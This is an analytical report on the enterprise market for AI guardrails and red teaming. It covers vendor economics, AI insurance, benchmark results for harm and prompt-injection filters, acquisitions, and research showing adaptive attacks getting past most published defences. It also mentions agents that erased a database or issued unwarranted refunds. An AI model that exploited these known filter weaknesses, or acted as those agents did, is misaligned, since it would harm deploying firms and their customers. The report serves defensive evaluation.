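In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, Kolter doubted this because customers may not want to rely on one company, and because enterprises' particular needs come first for a specialist but not for a lab. The first reason matters to the bank because it uses models from two labs. If each lab supplied its own controls, the bank would have to write its rules twice and check that both systems interpreted them the same way. If it later replaced one of the labs, it would have to start again with the new one. Regulators may also press banks to avoid relying on a single supplier. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, published draft practices for financial firms that cover concentration in the AI supply chain, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The Board can't impose these practices on banks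 itself.

Surveys show that many large companies use several labs' models. The venture capital firm a16z polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, drawn from the Global 2000 list of the world's largest companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Of those polled, 81% were testing or already running models from at least three families, compared with 68% the year before, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Because a16z has invested in OpenAI, it has a reason to overstate OpenAI's lead, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how many companies also use models from OpenAI's rivals.

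The 81% includes trials, which cost little to start. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Those shares add up to 122%, so between 22% and 44% of the companies a16z polled, a sizable minority, used both in production.

Other figures point the same way but have weaknesses of their own:

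- Datadog, which sells monitoring software, looked at what thousands of its customers actually run. It found that 69% of companies use three or more models, as reported by Knowles (2026), in *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures*. But three models can all come from one lab.
- In a survey published by Box, 44% of respondents called using several models the best way to scale AI, and 23% said they standardise on one (Box's *Change*). Box sells software that works with many labs' models, so it benefits if companies agree.
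- In July 2026, 36% of the largest American companies were open to replacing a main AI platform within a year, according to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*. Being open to a change is much easier than making one.

Kolter's second reason looks plausible given the sums involved. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that organisations will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue has passed $40 billion and Anthropic's has reportedly passed $65 billion. Even if the two labs captured the entire market, their combined revenue would grow by less than 3%.

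But the labs have become more interested in security since Kolter spoke. Both now sell tools that find and fix weaknesses in customers' software. Dotan and colleagues found startup founders who use the labs' models instead of some outside security consultants. Finding a bug in the bank's website is a different job from stopping a bad refund, but the same manager probably pays for both. OpenAI has also bought Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications.

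### Good enough, and already on the invoice

A lab can win a bank's business without building the best guardrail. If the price of its model includes a reasonable one, the bank has to decide whether a better one from an outside firm is worth another contract, another security review and another bill. Many buyers would settle for the included guardrail, especially if they had never been attacked.

The bank's existing software suppliers can do the same, and they are a bigger threat to firms like Gray Swan than the labs are. A lab's guardrail is least attractive to a company that uses several labs, but a cloud or security company can sell one that works with all of them. Redpanda, another company's platform for agents, already includes Amazon's guardrails. Splunk, which many large companies use to monitor their systems, offers to check an agent's proposed actions against a policy before any tool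 runs, which is very close to what Cygnal does.

Established suppliers can quickly add the kinds of controls that security startups sell. Runlayer, a startup that secures the connections between agents and their tools, raised $11 million in November 2025, and a competitor, Helmet Security, raised $9 million the next month. By March 2026, Cisco had added similar controls to one of its existing products, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gartner's John-David Lovelock, quoted in Kaohoon International's *Gartner Expects Worldwide AI Spending to Total $2.5 Trillion in 2026*, expects that enterprises will mostly get AI from their current software suppliers in 2026.

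The startups also sell similar products. Several of those listed in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) offer some mix of tools that find a company's AI agents, test them with attacks before launch and monitor them afterwards. Presidio, a firm that resells such products, told Alspach that it increasingly tries to distinguish startups with lasting value from those that offer one narrow feature.

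Bundling is a weaker objection to Kolter's prediction that enterprises would buy robustness from outside the labs than to his business plan, because a bank that gets its guardrail from Splunk is still buying from outside the labs. A specialist can still win customers if its product withstands skilled attackers significantly better than the bundled one and customers can tell. Most banks can't judge this themselves, so they would need a test they trusted.

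### What enterprises spend, and what makes them buy

Gartner expects spending on securing AI to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027.

| Type of product | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI applications | $508 million | $851 million |
| Controlling how employees use AI | $433 million | $749 million |
| Governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million |
| Gateways | $251 million | $429 million |
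| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |

These are forecasts, and almost half of the money falls under "other", so they don't show how much goes to guardrails or red teaming. Gartner puts all AI spending in 2026 at $2.52 trillion, so organisations would spend about 11 cents on securing AI for every $100 spent on AI overall. Much of the larger figure presumably pays for data centres, which makes the comparison look worse than it is.

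Security managers have money, but they also have more to spend it on. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 of them and found that over 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027. Those budgets have to cover protecting ordinary systems, securing the company's own AI and defending against attackers who use AI. In slides from its March 2026 survey, BCG reports that security chiefs expect AI to push up spending for another year or two before growth returns to normal. BCG advises companies on such decisions, so it has some interest in the subject seeming urgent.

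The evidence on what triggers a purchase is much weaker, and the best account comes from a seller. Fredrikson told Latent Space in June 2026 that customers often come to Gray Swan after they have released an agent, seen it misbehave and failed to fix it with better instructions. A blogger may have shown how to steal passwords through the product, or the agent may have erased a company's live database without any attacker involved. He said more customers had started to come before launch in the two or three months before the interview.

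Fredrikson's account covers only the companies that call him, not those that solved the problem with ordinary permissions or accepted whatever Cisco offered. Kolter also said he expected these worries to spread from labs to all enterprises over the next year. Gray Swan raised money largely to expand its enterprise sales, so in mid-2026 it was still partly betting on a large enterprise market.

### Who pays for the agent's mistakes?

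Insurers could give enterprises another reason to buy by refusing to cover untested agents. Until recently, ordinary business policies usually didn't mention AI, and insurers often paid for losses they hadn't priced. Insurers had the same problem with hacking twenty years ago, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). They excluded hacking from ordinary policies and then built a large business in separate cyber insurance.

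In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, according to a lawyer interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover bad advice.

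Cyber insurers have mostly gone the other way. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing or adapting their policies for AI agents, and insurers in this market are generally clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports. Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re (through a product called aiSure) sell separate cover for losses such as those from a model's false statements. The bank's position would depend on how its agent went wrong:

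| What the agent does | Where the bank might claim | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's hidden instruction makes it send out customers' data | Cyber insurance | Probably little, because this resembles an ordinary attack |
| With no attacker involved, it refunds thousands of people who were owed nothing | Cyber or professional liability insurance | The agent used access that the bank gave it, so the insurer may say there was no security breach |
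| It tells a shop that a customer is a fraudster, and he sues for libel | General liability insurance | The insurer may have adopted the new exclusion |
| It invents a fee waiver that the bank has to honour | A separate AI policy | The bank may not have one |

The second row is the most difficult for insurers because one flaw in a popular model could lead hundreds of companies' agents to make the same mistake in the same week, and insurers have few past claims to price that risk from. Verisk's Jenny Soubra said some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events. Many others still don't mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

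AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is an attempt to show which agents are safe enough to insure. Where the requirements apply, outside experts must test an agent at least every three months to see whether it:

- gives in to attackers
- produces harmful answers
- strays outside its job
- creates other serious risks that the company has identified
- makes things up
- misuses its tools

The company must also restrict what the agent's tools can do, keep records of its actions, and plan for failures. In AIUC's example, a company shows that it has limited the agent's refund tool, and a tester then tries to get refunds that the agent shouldn't give. The company fixes whatever the tester finds, and the tester tries again.

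Accredited auditors check the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate. AIUC therefore earns money from the companies it certifies, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Insurance can correct some of the resulting bias, because an insurer that accepts a dangerous agent has to pay for the damage. This works best if whoever bears the losses can also replace the tester. But generous cover can also give a bank less reason to prevent mistakes, unless the insurer charges more for a badly protected agent.

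AIUC also recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after any important change, including a new version of the underlying model. Labs replace their models often and the bank uses two of them, so it could need several new assessments a year even if it changed nothing itself. Vendors with automated tests would benefit, because few enterprises would pay for a team of human attackers that often.

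There is little sign so far that insurance has led many firms to buy testing. Fredrikson says AIUC brings Gray Swan customers, and Kolter says Gray Swan has helped AIUC assess companies' risks, but neither gives a number. Kolter added that the industry doesn't yet have a framework that regulators generally accept, and that he would like to know why companies seek this insurance at all. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, says most companies haven't bought AI policies and many have lost cover without noticing (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

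Some startups want to sell guardrails and insurance together. Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would have a strong reason to make its guardrail work, because it would pay when the guardrail failed. Fredrikson expects demand for AI insurance to rise sharply after the first major public breach caused by prompt injection. He says damaging breaches have already happened without becoming public, and that some of the victims went to Gray Swan as a result.

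## Do bought guardrails work?

An insurer or a bad incident may push the bank towards buying a guardrail, but it is worth paying for only if it stops something that the model and the free filters would let through. Independent tests give the bank little reason to pay for the simplest job, recognising harmful requests. The bank has a better reason to pay if it needs to enforce its own rules, but most of the evidence on this use comes from sellers.

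### What the bank can have for nothing

OpenAI runs a free moderation service that scores text for harms such as violence. It has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against a policy the user writes. Meta's Llama Guard checks for harmful content, and Meta's much smaller Prompt Guard checks for jailbreaks and injections. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful and harassing content, according to *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 such models. Anyone can also download the Meta and Google models.

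Cloud companies offer filters alongside their other services. Google has Model Armor, and Microsoft has Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft also has Prompt Shields, which detects prompt injections, and has connected it to its security product Defender for Cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Kolter told Latent Space that he couldn't say why labs give filters away, but he thinks they recognise that customers need something beyond the base model.

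Most of these tools check for a fixed list of harms that doesn't include unlicensed pension advice. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing product, lists OpenAI's moderation service, Prompt Guard 2 and Meta's LlamaFirewall among the tools that can't apply a different policy to each request. The bank's only free option from a big American lab is gpt-oss-safeguard, and the bank's staff would have to host it, write the policy and test the result.

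General filters do badly on rules their developers didn't have in mind. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, using the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LLM Guard, a free filter from the security company Protect AI, and three versions of Llama Guard averaged between 0.13 and 0.51 out of 1. A filter that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a test where half the examples broke the rules.

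*AprielGuard* (2025), a paper in which developers introduce their own filter, reports that Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite also don't cover jailbreaks of agents.

### Free filters against a paid one

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, an independent study by Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), found that specialised filters were often worse at recognising harmful requests than general models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. GPT-4 recognised every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 63%. LLM Guard, another filter, caught none of the plainly worded requests in nine of eleven categories. The test was partly unsuited to LLM Guard, which mostly looks for signs of a jailbreak, but a buyer could easily make the same mistake of expecting it to catch plainly worded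 harmful requests.

The general models also answered many of the requests they had identified as harmful, up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. A second check can therefore add protection even if it uses the same model.

By 2026 the best specialised filters had caught up. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who had no guardrail to sell, tested 33 systems in *BELLS-O* (2026). They left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers because customers can't buy them separately. The table gives some of their results on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, none of them disguised.

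| Filter | Terms | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | Free to download | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 seconds |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial, with a free tier | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 seconds |
| GPT-5.2, asked whether the request is harmful | Paid general model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | Free to download | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 seconds |
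| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Free to download | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 seconds |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Cloud service | 52.9% | 1.7% | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Free to download | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 seconds |

The Azure figures come from one run, and ShieldGemma covers only some of the eleven kinds of harm in the test. Lakera Guard ran on its default settings, which a paying customer could adjust. Still, a free Chinese model caught more than the commercial filter and raised far fewer false alarms.

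Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful requests worded as jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests that the testers had worded the same way. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones, but it took about six times as long. Lakera could reasonably argue that a request worded as a jailbreak is suspicious even if its content is harmless.

Specialized detectors did best against prompt injection. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks with a 14.4% false-alarm rate, and PIGuard, which is free, caught 92.1% with a 0.3% false-alarm rate. No general model caught more than 69.2%, although Waibl and colleagues asked those models about harm rather than injection.

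Neither study tested Gray Swan's Cygnal or put a filter on a working agent. Testing on a working agent matters because developers' own tests show that a filter can also stop the agent from finishing harmless tasks. In *CT0* (2026), the developer's filter cut successful injections from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut the number of harmless tasks the agent finished from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a second version of the filter, 2 injections succeeded and the agent finished 22 harmless tasks. A buyer who saw only the injection figures would think the two versions were nearly equal.

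Checking what an agent plans to do, as Fredrikson advises, may also cause more false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on AI agents that control robots. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4% of harmless tasks when it checked the agent's plan, compared with 2.7% when it checked what the agent perceived. Meta didn't train Llama Guard to judge robots' plans, so a filter designed to check a bank's payments might do much better.

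Delay is a smaller problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, found that most add no more than half a second. That hardly matters in one chat reply, but an agent that takes 200 actions and waits 0.2 seconds for each check loses 40 seconds.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the bank's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of those actions are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise

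0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms and

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and five malicious actions would still get through. If each alarm took two minutes to review, the bank would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. To produce as many real alarms as false ones, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

Public tests are far too small to identify such a filter. Waibl and colleagues used 300 harmless requests, and they estimate that a filter that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.3%. At the bank, that would mean up to about 13,000 false alarms a day. A tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%.

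A second filter could recheck every alarm. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two filters trained on similar examples will often misclassify the same action, so the bank would probably see a smaller improvement.

### Attackers who adapt

BELLS-O used attacks prepared in advance, but a real attacker can see how an attack fails and change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences in this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

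Four of the twelve defences were filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard, Model Armor and a detector from Protect AI, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard is the free detector that caught 92.1% of the prepared injections in BELLS-O, so a high score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how a filter will perform against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they attacked.

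These attackers could use a lot of computing power, which a real thief might lack, and the automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a vendor can hide. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are probably most of the people attacking a bank's chatbot.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for filters. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that an adaptive attack got past many defences, and that defences that did well on one task often failed on another. It also describes a case that may be impossible to filter. If a user asks for a summary of a company's finances and an attacker has put false figures in the source document, there is no suspicious instruction to detect.

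Fixed rules outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds against nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the model's answers before they were sent, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This was probably an easy case for code, because the attacker was seeking particular secrets that the code could look for.

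*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to each tool an agent tries to use. Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The tests covered only one small model and one kind of adaptive attack, but both studies support enforcing rules like the bank's $200 refund limit in ordinary code.

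### Fifty tries

An attacker who can try again doesn't need a good chance of success each time. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Suppose instead that a trick always works on 5% of the bank's tasks and never works on the others. A single attempt still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but repeating it 50 times on the same task doesn't raise the chance of success.

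Real attacks fall somewhere in between. In a test by Gray Swan, which sells guardrails, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others.

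An attacker may also do better than if the tries were independent, because one who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fortieth try than on the first. As with a popular model, a trick that beats a popular filter may work on every customer, so the attacker needs to make the 50 tries only once.

Models' own defences are improving quickly, so a bought filter has fewer prompt injections to catch. Anthropic reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a Gray Swan test the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 (The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). Both tests come from companies with a commercial interest. Even if the results are accurate, finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with a weakness in about 2% of similar scenarios.

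Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, give the best indication of what extra safeguards add to a strong model. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. That is a real improvement, but the risk is still too high for a bank to let such an agent move money unsupervised. Even after some 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant all failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) still wouldn't use an agent anywhere that an injection could do irreversible damage.

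### A market for lemons

Guardrail vendors face the same problem as red teams, whose customers can't easily tell careful work from careless. The economist George Akerlof described it in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his main example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the guardrails on sale are good and half are poor:

| | Worth to the bank each year | Cost to the vendor each year |
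|---|---|---|
| Good guardrail | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Poor guardrail | $20,000 | $10,000 |

A bank that can't tell good guardrails from poor ones will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of good guardrails can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market or lower their quality. Once banks realise that only poor guardrails are left, they will pay no more than $20,000. Nobody then supplies good guardrails, although every bank would have gained by buying them for $80,000.

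Guardrails are even harder for buyers to judge than used cars. A bank that buys one will notice false alarms within a day, but it may never learn of an attack that got through. A month with no known attacks doesn't show that the guardrail works, because perhaps nobody attacked. Vendors therefore have a stronger reason to reduce false alarms and lower prices than to catch more attacks.

Sellers' published tests don't solve this problem, because the results depend so much on the examples tested. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged none of the harmless requests. In *Exstill* (2026), a chip developer's comparison that included its own filters, it flagged at least 17.8% of the harmless items, compared with 9.8% for the developer's larger filter. Both results could be correct, since some harmless requests look much more dangerous than others.

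Some sellers point out that a competitor's score can depend on how the product was tested. *Gate AI* (2026), a seller's comparison of its own product with Lakera Guard, objects that one of Lakera's headline figures came from Lakera's internal test, run after tuning for each customer. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a seller's comparison of fifteen filters, acknowledges that a competitor's low score may reflect how the testers connected it.

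A detector can also do well in tests by learning to recognise where an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, trained detectors on a mixture of 18 collections of text and measured how often they gave a malicious example a higher score than a harmless one. They did so 99.6% of the time on new examples from the same collections, but only 91.2% of the time on collections he had left out of the training. No vendor has trained on a bank's own messages, so a bank should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

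### Would a public ranking help?

The public ranking in BELLS-O is a clear improvement on sellers' tests, and it would let the bank rule out the worst products. Waibl and colleagues point out that an earlier public index came from a guardrail vendor, Guardrails AI, whose products ranked first in most categories. But even independent testers can favour a product by accident. In BELLS-O's first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. Another Mistral model had generated some of the test examples, and after the testers had those examples reworded, the small model's score fell to 94%.

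A ranking becomes less useful once vendors train on its examples. An attacker that adapts to each product is harder to train for, and PIArena lets anyone test a defence against such an attacker. However, Geng and colleagues used it to test freely available defences, so the bank can't yet use their results to judge whether a commercial product is worth its price.

A better test would give the same attackers the same agent, once with each guardrail and once with none. Competitors have already worked together on a similar test of models. Gray Swan ran a contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan sells a guardrail, so somebody else would have to run the equivalent contest for guardrails. The British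 institute would be a natural candidate, since it helped with this contest and gave BELLS-O a grant.

Buyers also need comparable figures on how well the underlying models resist attacks, because a guardrail adds less to a model that already resists them. According to VentureBeat's comparison of recent models, in 2026 Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of use, including coding and browsing, while OpenAI published them for one and Google for none.

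Until a shared test exists, the bank can run two or three guardrails in monitoring mode and compare their false alarms. It can then pay a red team to attack its agent with and without each guardrail. A large bank can afford this, and smaller banks could share the cost if their agents did similar work.

Akerlof pointed out that sellers can also offer guarantees. If a vendor promises to pay for the damage when its guardrail fails, as the startup Harbor plans to, buyers have a reason to trust the product, because a vendor with a poor guardrail would soon go bankrupt making the same promise. The guarantee covers only the failures that someone discovers, so the bank would still need good records of what its agents did.

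## Who is buying the safety vendors?

Two of the filters in those independent tests now belong to large security companies. Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025, and Palo Alto Networks had already bought Protect AI, the maker of LLM Guard. Labs have bought a few vendors too. Ownership matters because a lab may not want to show an unreleased model to a rival's subsidiary, and because an enterprise's vendor may be testing models that its new owner sells.

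### Sixteen deals

The table lists the main purchases from 2024 to early December 2026. Most of the prices, some of which are estimates, come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and many of the dates come from Security Careers Help, a careers website. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) and Palmer's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) cover several of the later deals. A dash means no confirmed price.

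| Type of buyer | Announced | Buyer | Vendor | What the vendor sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security company | August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Tests of AI models | About $500 million (estimate) |
| | April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for models and applications | $650–700 million |
| | May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Controls on companies' use of AI | About $105 million |
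| | June 2025 | Snyk | Invariant Labs | Security for agents | – |
| | August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of AI use | About $250 million |
| | September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | AI governance | $300–350 million |
| | September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails | $180 million |
| | September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails | About $300 million |
| | September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Monitoring of AI use | About $260 million |
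| | November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Red teaming | – |
| | May 2026 | Akamai | LayerX | Control of AI use in browsers | About $205 million |
| | November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Red teaming (deal still open on 9 November) | – |
| Other software company | August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Red teaming and guardrails | – |
| Lab | August 2025 | Anthropic | Humanloop (founders and most of the team) | Evaluation of AI applications | – |
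| | March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Red teaming and evaluation | – |
| | October 2026 | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Confidential computing | – |

Security companies made twelve of the sixteen purchases, mostly to add a feature to something they already sold. CrowdStrike, for example, bought Pangea to extend its Falcon security platform, according to Forrester. Anaconda, which distributes software to programmers and data scientists, similarly bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

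The reported prices are only approximate, even for well-documented deals. Forrester puts the price of Protect AI at $650 million. Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised the buyer, puts it at $700 million in its *M&A Annual Review 2025*, while Software Strategies Blog (2026) estimates about $500 million.

The nine acquisitions with known prices total about $2.8 billion, which is what Gartner expects all organisations to spend on securing AI in 2026. The startups' sales were only part of that market, so the buyers must have been paying for future growth or a way to keep their existing customers. The largest buyers could easily afford these prices. By Software Strategies Blog's count, Protect AI made up only about 2% of the roughly $29 billion that Palo Alto spent on three acquisitions.

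Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, completed a far larger purchase in March 2026, its $32 billion takeover of Wiz. Wiz mainly secures companies' cloud systems, so it isn't a safety vendor in the sense used here. But Alphabet now owns a security business with many enterprise customers, and it could sell them guardrails too.

### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as a side project of Ian Webster, who led a team building AI products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. He found that ordinary security scanners couldn't test for prompt injection or detect when a model made promises it had no authority to make. He wrote his own tool on nights and weekends and gave it away, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. In 2024, he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it.

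Promptfoo tests a whole AI application, not just the model, by simulating a hostile user. To test an airline's booking agent, for example, it sends messages through the same chat window or programming interface a customer would use, and tries to get the agent to reveal another passenger's details or promise an impossible refund. When an attack succeeds, the tool records it, analyzes why it worked and tries a refined version to look for deeper problems.

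*Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by Webster and D'Angelo, reports that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month. It also says that teams at over 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 of the largest American companies by revenue, relied on it. Eight months earlier, only about 30 of those companies had been running the enterprise version in production. Some of the difference may be growth, but much of it is probably teams using the free version. Despite this wide use, investors had valued Promptfoo at only $86 million in July 2025, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, and it had 23 employees.

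OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026 without disclosing the price. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its month-old platform for companies that run AI agents. OpenAI (2026) said Frontier's customers would get automated red teaming and records of each test for their auditors. Early Frontier customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm.

So OpenAI bought Promptfoo mainly as a product for enterprises. It already had an automated attacker to test its own models. Kolter had expected labs to treat the enterprise market as a low priority, and the deal is evidence against that. It is little evidence either way on his other claim, that labs build their own robustness, because Promptfoo finds weaknesses in models but doesn't make them more robust.

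OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version of Promptfoo, and so far it has. In April the project's page listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. In June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Promptfoo keeps a customer's tests in a file that the customer can run on its own computers, rather than in OpenAI's dashboard as Evals did. Agent Security Index found a release from 25 October and code changes as recent as 9 November.

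### Can OpenAI's tool test OpenAI's rivals?

Suppose the bank uses Promptfoo to decide whether its complaints agent should run on an OpenAI model or an Anthropic one. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, so the bank would be comparing the two models with a tool that belongs to one of the vendors. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using several labs' models may prefer a neutral alternative, even though Promptfoo still works with all of them. This is a market researcher's forecast rather than evidence that customers have left. Sacra's suggested alternatives include Protect AI and SPLX, which now belong to the security companies Palo Alto and Zscaler, respectively. They are no longer independent, but they are still neutral between labs because neither owner sells a frontier model.

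The bank can check some of what the tool does. If Promptfoo reports that Claude leaked a customer's address, the bank can read the conversation to see whether it did. The code is public, so the bank's engineers can also look for rules that treat one lab's models differently. Promptfoo says that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine, which should ease worries that OpenAI will see the results.

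An attack that the tool doesn't try is much harder to notice. OpenAI could add its best new attacks on rival models and leave out those that work on its own models. It could also train its models on Promptfoo's attacks, which would make the models look more robust without any change to the tool. Anthropic can also train on the public attacks, but not on any that OpenAI keeps for Frontier. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done any of this.

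The bank can therefore use Promptfoo to find faults in its own agent, since any fault it finds is useful to know about. It should also use a tool with a different owner when choosing between labs. Free options include garak from the chipmaker Nvidia, PyRIT from Microsoft and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. Nvidia and Microsoft have commercial ties to labs too, so the institute's tool is the most neutral of the three.

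After a lab buys a vendor, a rival lab can also make that vendor less neutral by cutting off its access to the rival's models. A testing tool that lost access to one lab's models would be of little use for comparing labs. Ona, which provides environments for coding agents, reported that Anthropic intended to end Ona's access to its models and had linked the decision to OpenAI's planned acquisition of Ona. The deal hadn't closed, but Ona immediately stopped offering Anthropic models through its own account and moved customers' existing automations to OpenAI models. Ona isn't a safety vendor, and Promptfoo is less exposed because its users normally connect to each model with their own account. But Ona wasn't confident that Anthropic would keep letting Ona's customers do the same.

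### Anthropic and Opaque Systems

Opaque Systems sold confidential computing to enterprises that wanted to run AI agents on sensitive data. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 2021. In February 2026, Opaque (2026) announced that it had raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million.

Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October, according to *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026). But *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) describes Anthropic taking on Opaque's team while Opaque winds down. The difference matters to Opaque's customers, who can decide whether they trust the new owner if the product continues but have to find another supplier if it shuts down.

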